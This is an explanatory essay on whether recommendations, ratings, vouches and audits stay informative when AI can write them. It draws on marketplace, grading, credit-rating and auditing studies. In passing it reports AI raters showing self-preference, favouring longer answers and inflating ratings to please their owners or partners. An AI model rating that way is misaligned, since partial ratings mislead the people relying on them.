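The example doesn't show whether the agents used ratings or relied on their training. Armature also isn't a neutral source, since it sells services that help software companies get agents to choose their products. But its business suggests that companies will pay to influence agents' recommendations, so they would probably also try to influence any ratings that agents consulted.

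## Does a written recommendation still inform when AI can write it for nothing?

Posting a number in an agent registry never took much effort, but writing a good letter did, and readers could learn something from that effort alone. Kessler, an economist at the Wharton business school, told Fortune (2026) that a cover letter used to show real interest in a job because a good one took hours and "you couldn't do it for every firm". A language model can now draft one in seconds, so an applicant can send a tailored letter to every firm.

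### Effort and content

Suppose a manager recommends a programmer and describes how she rebuilt a payment system in three weeks. The reader learns something from the story itself, if it is true, and can also learn from how detailed it is. A manager who worked closely with the programmer can recall such details in minutes, but one who barely remembers her would have to search through old emails. Before AI could write letters, a detailed one was therefore a sign that the writer knew the person and thought she was worth the trouble.

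A model removes this difference, because it can use the programmer's CV to write an equally detailed letter for either manager. The detail therefore no longer shows that the manager knew her. The content keeps more of its value, because the model can include what the manager saw only if the manager describes it. But the model can also produce a convincing false story, so the content is still useful mainly to readers who can check it or have some reason to trust the person who signed the letter.

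An experiment at Tilburg University partly supports this distinction. According to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026), AI improved the standard parts of job seekers' letters but hardly changed their stated reasons for wanting the job, which recruiters often care about most. The better letters barely raised their chances of an interview. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* notes that the job seekers used ChatGPT 3.5, so newer models may well be better at inventing such reasons.

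### What happened to job applications

The best evidence on the lost effort comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers send a written proposal with each bid for a short job. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. To limit the cost, they scored all the proposals from before ChatGPT's release but only about 39% of the later ones. They also measured the time between a worker opening the job post and applying, which averaged only about a minute and a half before ChatGPT's release.

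| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps a bid as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | none detected |
| Extra chance of a five-star result if the time spent doubles | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

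The value of a better proposal fell by 42%. That figure understates the change because scores had also become more spread out, and the effect of each additional point on hiring fell by almost two thirds. Employers could still see differences between proposals, but those differences no longer predicted who would do the job well.

The time a worker spent was still informative, but employers couldn't observe it and could no longer infer it from the text. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. The results for completed jobs cover only workers whom employers hired, and the measure of success is itself a star rating, which may be inflated.

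Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the arrival of that tool on the same marketplace. On 19 April 2023, the platform gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a letter for a particular job. The researchers used eight months of data covering 5.8 million bids on web programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured how tailored a letter was by how closely its keywords matched those in the job post. After the launch, workers used the tool for about 17% of bids.

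The link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer then weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and a job offer disappeared. Employers couldn't see who had used the button. The link with hearing back weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for those written without it, so workers who still wrote each letter by hand got less credit for tailoring it. The button may not be responsible for all of the drop, because the researchers compared the whole market before and after its launch, and GPT-4 had come out five weeks before the launch.

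Employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which summarize their past work and reviews. The link between a worker's reputation score and hearing back from an employer grew by 22%. When AI makes writing easy, ratings can therefore matter more, which gives people more reason to game them, as the theory of muddled information predicts.

### Who gets hired when letters stop working

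To estimate the effect on able workers, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated it with proposals that contained no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had little except price to judge by. The average winning bid fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for the weaker hires, so workers bore most of the loss.

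These figures are for a complete loss of the signal, and the researchers observed less than that. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed in the first months after the tool's launch. That doesn't rule out the simulated effect, because the number of hires can stay the same while their quality falls.

The harm from this change depends on how good the remaining signals are. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. This may understate how informative reputation is. They infer workers' ability from the effort and prices workers choose, and in the same data a better reputation did predict five-star results.

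AI's effect on hiring can be smaller in other settings. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments with job candidates, entrepreneurs and people who evaluated them. According to Columbia Business School, AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. AI could even have the opposite effect if skilled people benefit much more from it than others do, according to a podcast episode with Cowgill.

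There is some evidence from Freelancer.com for each possibility. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from the button, which narrowed the gap between good and bad writers. But better writers spent longer editing its drafts, although more than three quarters of all drafts were sent within a minute. An extra 3.2 minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two thirds of the average chance for letters written with the tool. The editing itself may not have helped, because workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them anyway.

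### From applications to recommendations

Both Freelancer.com studies are about cover letters, which applicants write about themselves, so their percentages don't apply directly to recommendations, but the same mechanism probably does. The effort in a cover letter was evidence of the applicant's ability and interest, just as the effort in a recommendation was evidence of how well the recommender knew the applicant and how highly they thought of them. AI makes it harder to infer either kind of effort from the text.

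AI may also lead more lukewarm recommenders to sign letters. Lack of time gives them a polite excuse to refuse, but that excuse is less believable when a letter takes two minutes to write.

However, a recommender often has a continuing relationship with the reader, which an applicant lacks. In Galdin and Silbert's data, more than 99.9% of applications came from workers who had never worked for the employer they were applying to. A professor may write to the same graduate school every year, and the school can compare each letter with how the student turned out. AI doesn't change what the school learns from that comparison.

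Ratings within a letter should also stay informative. Filling in a form like the one in the South African experiment never took much effort, so AI can't reduce that effort by much.

The length and detail of a recommendation have never signaled effort when the writer is an AI agent, because an agent can write a long, specific recommendation almost as easily as a short, vague one. A relying party can therefore learn only from the recommendation's content and from who signed it. Relying parties that are themselves AI models may still give weight to apparent effort, since AI judges tend to prefer longer answers.

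### Asking for a named person's word

Some institutions have responded by asking newcomers to find someone to vouch for them. Mitchell Hashimoto's *Vouch* (2026) is a tool for open-source software projects, which traditionally let strangers propose changes to their code. Hashimoto writes that for over 20 years, the work of understanding a project and preparing a change kept out many unqualified contributors. AI tools now let people produce plausible changes they don't understand.

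Hashimoto's own project, Ghostty, asks a newcomer to describe what they want to change and why, in their own words and without AI. If a maintainer (someone who runs the project) approves, the newcomer can submit code. Software closes submissions from anyone else. AI could write this description too, so the protection depends on the maintainer's judgment.

By default, only people with permission to change the project's code can vouch, although a later update lets a project keep a separate list of people who can vouch. They can also publicly denounce someone, which blocks that person. The tool sets no penalty for a bad vouch, but the person who vouched or a colleague will have to deal with the bad code.

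Eleven days after Hashimoto created the project, Ecosyste.ms recorded 3,024 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 45 copies. Those numbers show interest in the idea but don't show whether it improved the code that projects received.

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, has had endorsements for years, but a university email address used to be enough for most newcomers to avoid needing one. As Jones (2026) reports, since 21 January 2026 first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. Researchers can still get one automatically in some cases. In mathematics, *Math Endorsement* requires both an institutional email address and a paper that a co-author has already posted.

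To endorse others on arXiv, a researcher must have posted a certain number of papers in the field over roughly the past five years. Endorsers should know the person or look at the paper, but they needn't check that the work is correct. arXiv can revoke their right to endorse. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a heavier penalty, a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026).

It is hard to tell whether the new rule has worked. The total number of submissions is a poor measure of its effect on newcomers, because it includes papers by established authors, who don't need endorsements. A better test would compare how many newcomers' papers arXiv's moderators rejected before and after the change. arXiv has since limited all authors to two new papers a month, which suggests that endorsement alone didn't reduce the volume enough.

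### Would vouches inflate too?

People will press for recommendations that grant them access. Researchers without contacts already post on public forums asking any eligible stranger to endorse them for arXiv. At least one astronomer refuses all such requests for lack of time. Another endorser, Monperrus, asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review as part of the decision. If many endorsers did this and simply followed the result, arXiv would be getting an AI model's opinion under a person's name.

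Inflation seems less likely in a single software project, because people who vouch for a contributor have to help deal with that person's bad contributions. An arXiv endorser has less to lose, since moderators and readers deal with a bad paper. But arXiv doesn't tell the author how an endorser voted, which should make refusing easier.

Projects can weaken this protection by sharing their lists. Vouch lets one project accept people whom another has approved. In *Show HN*, Rosslazer describes an index that collects the public lists, gives more weight to popular projects and calculates a score for each person. The planned next step is to use this data to approve contributors automatically. A vouch would then admit someone to many projects, while the person who gave it would bear only a small part of the harm from a mistake.

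Sharing vouches can make them less informative even if no voucher becomes more lenient. Suppose each voucher independently approves half of the good newcomers who ask and 5% of the bad ones, and one approval is enough to get in everywhere.

| Vouchers a newcomer can ask | Good newcomers who get in | Bad newcomers who get in | Likelihood ratio of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
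| 5 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 92% | 1.1 |

The decline would be slower if those who vouch tended to reject the same people, or if newcomers gave up after a few refusals. arXiv also requires only one endorsement per field, but when endorsers refuse someone, it asks them to record a negative vote, so it could notice someone who keeps asking. Vouch can record a denouncement, but a maintainer who ignores a request leaves no warning for other projects.

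Requiring several approvals would keep out more bad newcomers, but also more good ones who don't know anybody. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, warns that restrictions can most affect first-time contributors acting in good faith. Godot Engine (2026), which makes software for building games, plans to let newcomers start with bug fixes and documentation. They would need a maintainer's permission to propose new features until the project had accepted more than three of their changes.

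## Do private ratings, rankings or quotas on top marks help?

A platform that can't choose its raters can still change what it asks them and who sees the answers. It can hide ratings until both sides have submitted theirs, reword the scale, ask for a ranking, or limit how many top marks each rater may give. Marketplaces have tried hidden ratings and reworded scales with real customers. The case for rankings and quotas is mostly theoretical, although Harvard is about to try a quota on student grades.

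### Hiding ratings to prevent retaliation

Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined some 700,000 transactions and found signs of retaliation. When both sides left a bad rating, the seller's came second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating after receiving one typically did so in less than a day, compared with three days after receiving a positive one.

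Retaliation appeared in less than 1.2% of the transactions where both sides left ratings, partly because buyers avoided provoking sellers by keeping quiet about bad experiences or waiting for the seller to rate first. The threat of retaliation can therefore distort many ratings even if sellers rarely retaliate.

Bolton and colleagues tested two remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students. Sellers chose the quality of the goods they delivered, and buyers could see sellers' past ratings before bidding. One group used eBay's existing system. In the "blind" group, neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own. A third group used the same system as the first, but buyers could add a rating from 1 to 5 that the seller couldn't see or answer.

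| | Existing system | Blind ratings | Extra one-sided rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Change in the value that trade created | – | +16% (not significant) | +27% |

Both remedies made a good score more informative, but blind ratings also made people less willing to rate. Under the open system, people had often left a good rating in the hope of getting one back.

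In 2007, eBay adopted the extra rating and showed sellers only averages, once at least ten buyers had responded. The change revealed some dissatisfaction that public ratings hid. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest private marks still left a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against only 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who gave the lowest private marks and a negative public rating.

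A year later, eBay stopped sellers from leaving buyers anything but positive ratings, so sellers could no longer retaliate with a negative one. Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* cites a study that found buyers were more satisfied afterwards. But public ratings remained extremely high, and most unhappy buyers still didn't complain in public. Between 2011 and 2014, the median seller's record was 100% positive, and buyers complained to customer service three times as often as they left negative ratings.

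A missing rating can be informative. Tadelis and a co-author divided each seller's positive ratings by all their sales, so that a buyer who left no rating counted against the seller. The median score fell from 100% to 67%, and the scores spread out. When eBay used this measure to order search results for a random group of buyers, those buyers were more likely to buy again. eBay kept the measure private. Publishing it would have given sellers a reason to pester every silent buyer for a rating.

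### More critical ratings, but no better choices

In May and June 2014, the Airbnb experiment mentioned earlier tested simultaneous reviews, which stay hidden until guest and host have both written one or a deadline has passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, report that the share of guests' reviews with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%.

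When Airbnb stopped letting guests and hosts see each other's reviews before writing their own, one-star ratings by guests fell by 31% (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020, *Tit for Tat?*). Open reviews had apparently produced some undeserved bad ratings as well as undeserved good ones, because guests could punish a host who had criticized them. The average rating dropped by only 0.25%. Unlike the students in the laboratory, Airbnb's users became more willing to leave reviews, partly because they had to write one to see what the other side had written.

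Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that the more candid reviews helped guests avoid bad listings, but the reviews changed so little that any benefit may have been too small to detect. Rating inflation persisted after Airbnb introduced simultaneous reviews everywhere in July 2014. Decker (2022) reports in *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* that more than 71% of Airbnb's US listings displayed five stars in 2019.

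A second Airbnb experiment shows why a platform shouldn't judge a new design by how critical the ratings become. Airbnb offered some guests who hadn't left a review a $25 coupon for writing one. They wrote 70% more reviews, and the share with five stars fell by eight percentage points. But guests' later matches with listings got slightly worse. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* attributes this to the paid-for reviews, which were harsher but less closely related to quality than the others.

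How much it helps to keep AI agents' ratings private depends on who wants those ratings to be high. Privacy could help when agents from two unrelated companies rate each other after a job, because neither could punish the other for criticism or check that the other had kept a promise to praise it. A platform can also hide the stakes from the rater, which should reduce the leniency that models showed when a low grade would make a partner lose its place.

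Keeping ratings private doesn't help if the rater's owner is the one who wants them inflated. The owner writes the agent's instructions and can usually read its output, so the agent usually can't hide a candid rating from its owner. If a software company's agent praises the company's own products, hiding those ratings from the public could even make matters worse, because outsiders couldn't see that the agent always favours the same firm.

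### Changing the words on the scale

A rater may give a mediocre worker five stars without feeling dishonest, because people now take five stars to mean "acceptable". It is harder to call that worker "the best I've hired". Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested whether wording like this would make ratings less generous on the freelance marketplace where Filippas and colleagues had measured inflation.

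For 90 days in summer 2018, the platform added an optional private question to the form that employers fill in after a job. It randomly assigned employers to one of six versions of the question or to a group with no extra question, and 66,755 employers submitted feedback. Each version had six answers. On the verbal scales, three were positive, one was neutral and two were negative, so that an employer could praise a worker without using the top mark.

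| What the employer rated | Top answer | Average answer (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance, as a number | 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall performance, in words | "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Performance compared with expectations | "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |
| Worker compared with others hired | "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| The same comparison, with a promise that it wouldn't affect the worker's score | "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.78 |
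| The same comparison, with answers in random order | "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.46 |

On the numerical scale, 80.6% of answers were the top mark, compared with at most 35.8% on any verbal scale. The question about overall performance was identical in the numerical and verbal versions, so the difference came from the answer options. Promising employers that their answer wouldn't affect the worker had no detectable effect.

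The verbal scales also better predicted whether an employer would rehire a worker during the test. Workers who got a 5 were rehired at 1.18 times the average rate, while those called the best their employer had hired were rehired at 1.56 times the average rate. Part of that gap is expected, since a label that fewer workers receive should pick out better ones. The lower ratings are stronger evidence. Employers almost never rehired anyone they had given less than a 5, so the number worked much like a yes or no, whereas on the verbal scales the chance of rehiring fell gradually from one answer to the next.

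Ratings on the new scales didn't visibly rise during the 90 days, whereas ratings on a numerical scale that the platform launched in 2007 rose by about 0.3 stars in the first three months. But employers who gave many ratings became more generous, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings. The new ratings were private, and earlier private ratings on this platform had started to rise once it published a score based on them. Garg and Johari's results therefore don't show whether ratings with the new wording would rise if workers' income depended on them.

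Rewording the rating options is easy to try with AI raters, but the reason it worked with employers may not apply to them. Garg and Johari think employers avoided the top answer because choosing it would have felt like lying, and a language model may not share that reluctance. An agent created for one job also has no earlier hires to compare with. A platform could instead give it samples of work at each level, then check whether it rates new work of known quality correctly. Rewording won't help if the owner has told the agent to give the highest mark available.

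### Why a ranking can be believed

The answer "Best Freelancer I've Hired" is partly a ranking, because it can't be true of everyone. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) explains why such comparisons can be credible even if the speaker exaggerates whenever possible. A professor who wants good jobs for all her students will call every one of them excellent, so employers ignore her. But if she says that Ana is better than Ben, she helps Ana and hurts Ben, so she can't exaggerate in favour of both.

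The professor also has to prefer the true order to the false one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh assume that she gains more from raising an employer's opinion of a student when the student is stronger, and that the employer wants to offer more to stronger students. The professor and the employer then agree about which student deserves more, even though they disagree about how much each deserves.

A long ranking can convey almost everything the rater knows. Suppose each agent's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. A relying party with no other information would do best to guess 0.5, with a typical error of 0.29. If a rater honestly ranks ten such agents, the best guess is 0.91 for the top one and 0.09 for the bottom one, and the typical error for an agent in the middle is 0.14. With 100 agents, that error falls to 0.05. The rater's general wish to exaggerate makes no difference,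 even when strong enough to make ordinary ratings uninformative.

These guesses depend on the relying party knowing how good agents usually are. A ranking alone doesn't show whether the best of ten agents is good enough to hire, or whether the worst is bad.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh also found that the rater may prefer not to reveal the full ranking. If the middle of three students would probably be rejected on a full ranking, the professor can do better by grouping the top two without saying which is best. They suggest this is one reason elite universities inflate grades or withhold them from employers.

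Favouritism is a greater danger, because comparisons often stop being credible when the rater gains much more from one candidate than another, as a stock analyst does when paid to promote a particular share. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that even an expert who cares nothing for the truth can always make some credible comparison, but the listener has to allow for the bias. Suppose a seller gains twice as much from a rise in buyers' opinion of product A as from an equal rise for product B. The seller has no reason to lie only if the claim that A is better raises buyers' opinion of A by half as much as it lowers their opinion of B. Buyers can't make that adjustment if they don't know how much the seller gains from each product.

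Rankings remove the effect of a judge's general generosity, since it can't move every agent up, but they don't remove the effect of its preference for particular agents, such as the self-preference in GPT-5.6 Terra's rankings. Such preferences are a serious problem with AI raters, whose owners' interests may be hidden.

### A budget of top marks

A quota works like a rough ranking. The platform limits how many top marks a rater can give, so a top mark given to a weak agent can't go to a strong one. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general version of this for people who each know their own preferences and face many similar decisions. Each person must report each preference as often as it would normally occur, and does best by being as truthful as that requirement allows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on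 Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the original paper but confirmed that the share of lies shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

Suppose a rater knows which of ten agents are reliable. It wants all ten hired, but prefers reliable agents to unreliable ones. On average, half of agents are reliable. Without a quota, the rater approves all ten, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. If it must approve exactly five, it chooses reliable agents first and makes errors only when the number of reliable agents among the ten isn't five.

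| Reliable agents among the ten | Reliable agents refused | Unreliable agents approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 |

If chance alone decides how many of the ten are reliable, the rater gets an average of 1.2 of them wrong. An approved agent is then reliable 88% of the time and a refused one 12%, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of about 7. With more agents, the reliable share tends to get closer to half, so the share of wrong marks falls to about 4% with 100 agents and 1.3% with 1,000.

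When all ten agents are good, the quota forces the rater to refuse five of them, and a relying party would give each of those five only a 12% chance of being reliable. A group of ten good agents would occur by chance only once in 1,024 groups, but it could be common if a filter such as an entry test had already removed the bad agents. If 90% of agents were reliable and the quota stayed at five, about four of every five refused agents would be good. The platform could raise the quota to nine, but it would first have to know how many agents were reliable, which is part of what it wanted to learn from the ratings.

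A quota also prevents a rater from reporting that a whole group is unusually strong. A fixed number of As would stop the schools in Chan and colleagues' model from passing off a weak class as a strong one, but a school with an exceptional class could no longer show it through its grades.

### Harvard's cap on A grades

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 to limit A grades. According to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, A grades had grown to two thirds of all letter grades in the college. From autumn 2027, instructors can give an A to no more than 20% of the undergraduates in a course, plus four more students. Grades of A-minus or below have no limit. The committee behind the plan called grade inflation a collective-action problem that no professor could fix alone.

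The four extra As matter most in small classes, where the number of excellent students varies most from year to year. Instructors can award six As in a seminar of ten (60%) and 34 in a lecture course of 150 (23%). Supporters expect As to fall to about a third of all grades.

In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026) writes that the share of philosophy students getting an A rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% last year. She plans to make assessments hard enough to stay within the cap while still giving an A-minus to everyone whose work is excellent. If other professors do the same, most of the class could get an A-minus. An A would be informative again, but grades might still not separate good students from mediocre ones.

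The main objection to a cap is the error in the ten-agent example. *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, argues that the cap makes little sense in advanced courses such as Mathematics 55, which admit only very well prepared students. Professors can also avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, which would give employers less information than inflated grades do. *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026), also in the Crimson, reports that some performance courses are already considering dropping letter grades.

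The college has urged professors to follow the cap this autumn, but it is too early to know whether the cap will make grades more informative. The faculty also voted to award honours by students' average percentile rank instead of their grade average, which should reduce the advantage of choosing courses with generous grades. Yale is debating its own cap (The College Fix, *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other*, 2026).

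### Getting round a quota with extra accounts

Harvard can enforce its cap because it knows who teaches each course and who is enrolled. Writers of the residency letters described earlier are asked to rank applicants, but the template alone can't stop them from placing too many in the top third. An open registry of agents has even less control, because one operator can open many accounts and choose which agents each account rates.

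Harvard's formula, which would let each account give top marks to 20% of the agents it rates plus four more, would fail where raters can easily open new accounts. An account that rated five agents could give all five the top mark, so someone who wanted to praise 100 agents would need only 20 accounts.

Without the four extra marks, an operator could get round a percentage limit by padding its ratings with bad marks. If an account can approve at most half of the agents it rates, it can praise ten favourites by giving bad marks to ten others. Those others could be empty registrations, which are plentiful on ERC-8004, or competitors. If they were competitors, the quota would encourage unfair criticism and still fail to stop unfair praise. Giving each account a fixed number of top marks would prevent this padding, but operators could still open more accounts.

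A quota is more likely to work inside one company or on a marketplace that verifies its customers. The marketplace could, for example, give each customer one top mark for every five jobs it pays for, so that customers would have to pay for more jobs to get more top marks. But a customer that hires only one or two agents would have few or no top marks to give, and the theory guarantees honest ratings only when the same rater judges many cases. Garg and Johari doubt that quotas suit online marketplaces at all.

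Limits on top marks also do nothing about mass-produced ratings in the middle of the scale. The 20 accounts that dominated the feedback on BNB Smart Chain usually gave a 70, so a limit on the number of 100s would have left most of that feedback in place.

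## Who should choose and pay the rater, and should the rater share the loss?

Even with private ratings and quotas, a rater who depends on the rated party for income has a reason to please it. A platform can counter this motive directly by choosing and paying the raters itself, or by making them lose money when an agent they vouched for fails. Regulators, employers and lenders have tried versions of both approaches on people and companies.

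### When the rated party pays

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. The issuer (the borrower that sells the bonds) pays for the ratings, so investors can read them for free. An issuer usually pays only if the agency publishes the rating, so it can look at a proposed rating and turn it down.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model an agency in this position. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability *p*. The agency runs a test that is right with probability *e*, then proposes a rating. The issuer buys only good ratings, so the agency earns nothing by reporting a bad result. If it calls the investment good anyway, it collects a fee *f*. But if the investment then defaults, investors discover the lie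 and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it *R*, the value of its future business. After a bad test result, the investment defaults with probability *e* × *p*, so the agency inflates the rating when

*f* > *e* × *p* × *R*

If the test is right 90% of the time and 20% of bad investments default, the chance of exposure is 18%, so the agency stays honest only if its future business is worth at least 5.6 times the fee. In a boom, when perhaps 5% of bad investments default, that business must be worth 22 times the fee. This is consistent with a study the researchers cite, which found that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

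Inflation also requires some investors to take ratings at face value. Investors who know the agency's incentives learn nothing from a good rating if the agency gives one to everybody. The more trusting investors there are, the more an issuer will pay for an inflated rating. An AI agent that hires anyone with a score above 90 would be trusting in the same way.

A second agency doesn't necessarily help, because issuers can shop for ratings. Suppose two honest agencies are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A bad investment has a 10% chance of a good rating from each agency but a 19% chance of a good rating from at least one, and the issuer can publish that rating and withhold the other. Wary investors will suspect that the missing rating was bad, but trusting investors won't. In the model, the market therefore does better with one honest agency than with two, although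 two honest agencies are better than one that inflates.

In 2008, the three largest rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge issuers of complex securities up front for their initial analysis. In the model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide bad ones. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro would therefore also make agencies publish every rating that an issuer requests. They warn that an agency paid in advance has little reason to do careful work, so somebody also has to check its methods.

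### What happened when a third agency grew

Many policymakers expected competition to improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others.

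Where Fitch gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields and became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, companies with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a safer "investment-grade" rating when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

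Shopping probably doesn't explain this, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every corporate bond anyway. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the two agencies' expected future profits. In the model, this means *R* fell, so the agencies had less to lose by inflating ratings.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings*. They found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that ratings by S&P and Moody's rose after Fitch gained share but fell after another agency, DBRS, gained share. So it is unclear whether competition inflates ratings, and none of these studies tests what happens when the rated party stops choosing and paying the rater.

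### An experiment with pollution auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested that. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the regulator a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but properly auditing a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

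In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. Each of these factories had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, and independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

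Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at factories that still chose their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The table covers all the pollutants they compared.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
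| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, a report of compliance had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 under the old system and 7 under the new one. Both figures are probably too high, since auditors must have reported some clean readings as dirty.

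Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The leniency therefore came mostly from the auditors' incentives rather than from a lack of skill or a shortage of honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

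The experiment can't show which part of the system mattered most, because the researchers introduced the parts as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests this pay had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. The parts probably depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, a factory could still look for a lenient auditor, even if a central fund paid the auditors.

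A marketplace for AI agents could copy this design by assigning raters at random, paying them from a small charge on every job and repeating some of their tests. But Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that refused an audit, and an open registry has no such power. In the draft of ERC-8004 published by Ethereum, an agent's owner or operator requests a check of the agent's work and names the validator. This is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The registry records every request, which makes it harder to hide a bad result, but an owner could still approach several validators privately and name only the most lenient.

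### How large a stake has to be

The other approach leaves raters free to choose whom they vouch for but makes them put up a stake, which they lose if the agent fails. Suppose a rater gains *g* by vouching for an agent it knows to be unreliable, perhaps as a bribe. With probability *d*, the agent's failure comes to light and the rater loses a stake of *S*. On average, the false vouch earns *g* − *dS*, so the stake deters it when

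*dS* ≥ *g*

If *g* is 5 and *d* is 0.1, the stake has to be at least 50. If only 1% of failures are discovered, it has to be at least 500. The condition for a credit rating agency to be honest has the same form, with the agency's future business as the stake.

Making raters stake money on their recommendations costs honest raters too, because good agents sometimes fail through bad luck. If that happens 2% of the time, an honest rater with a stake of 50 expects to lose 1 per vouch, and won't vouch unless somebody pays it at least that much.

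But a dishonest rater would also collect the payment, which raises its gain from a false vouch from 5 to 6. The stake then has to rise to 60, which raises the honest rater's expected loss to 1.2, so the payment has to rise again, and so on. If *h* is the chance that a good agent fails by bad luck, the stake settles at *g*/(*d* − *h*) and the payment at *h* times the stake.

| Chance that a good agent fails by bad luck | Stake needed | Payment an honest rater needs per vouch |
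|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 |
| 2% | 62.5 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 |
| 8% | 250 | 20 |
| 10% | no stake works | – |

A stake costs little when failures are good evidence that an agent is unreliable, but it becomes very expensive when good and bad agents fail almost equally often. Raters also lose the use of their money while the platform holds it.

Each vouch needs its own stake. If one stake of 50 backs 20 false vouches, the rater gains 100 from them. There is an 88% chance that at least one of the agents is exposed, so the expected loss is only 44.

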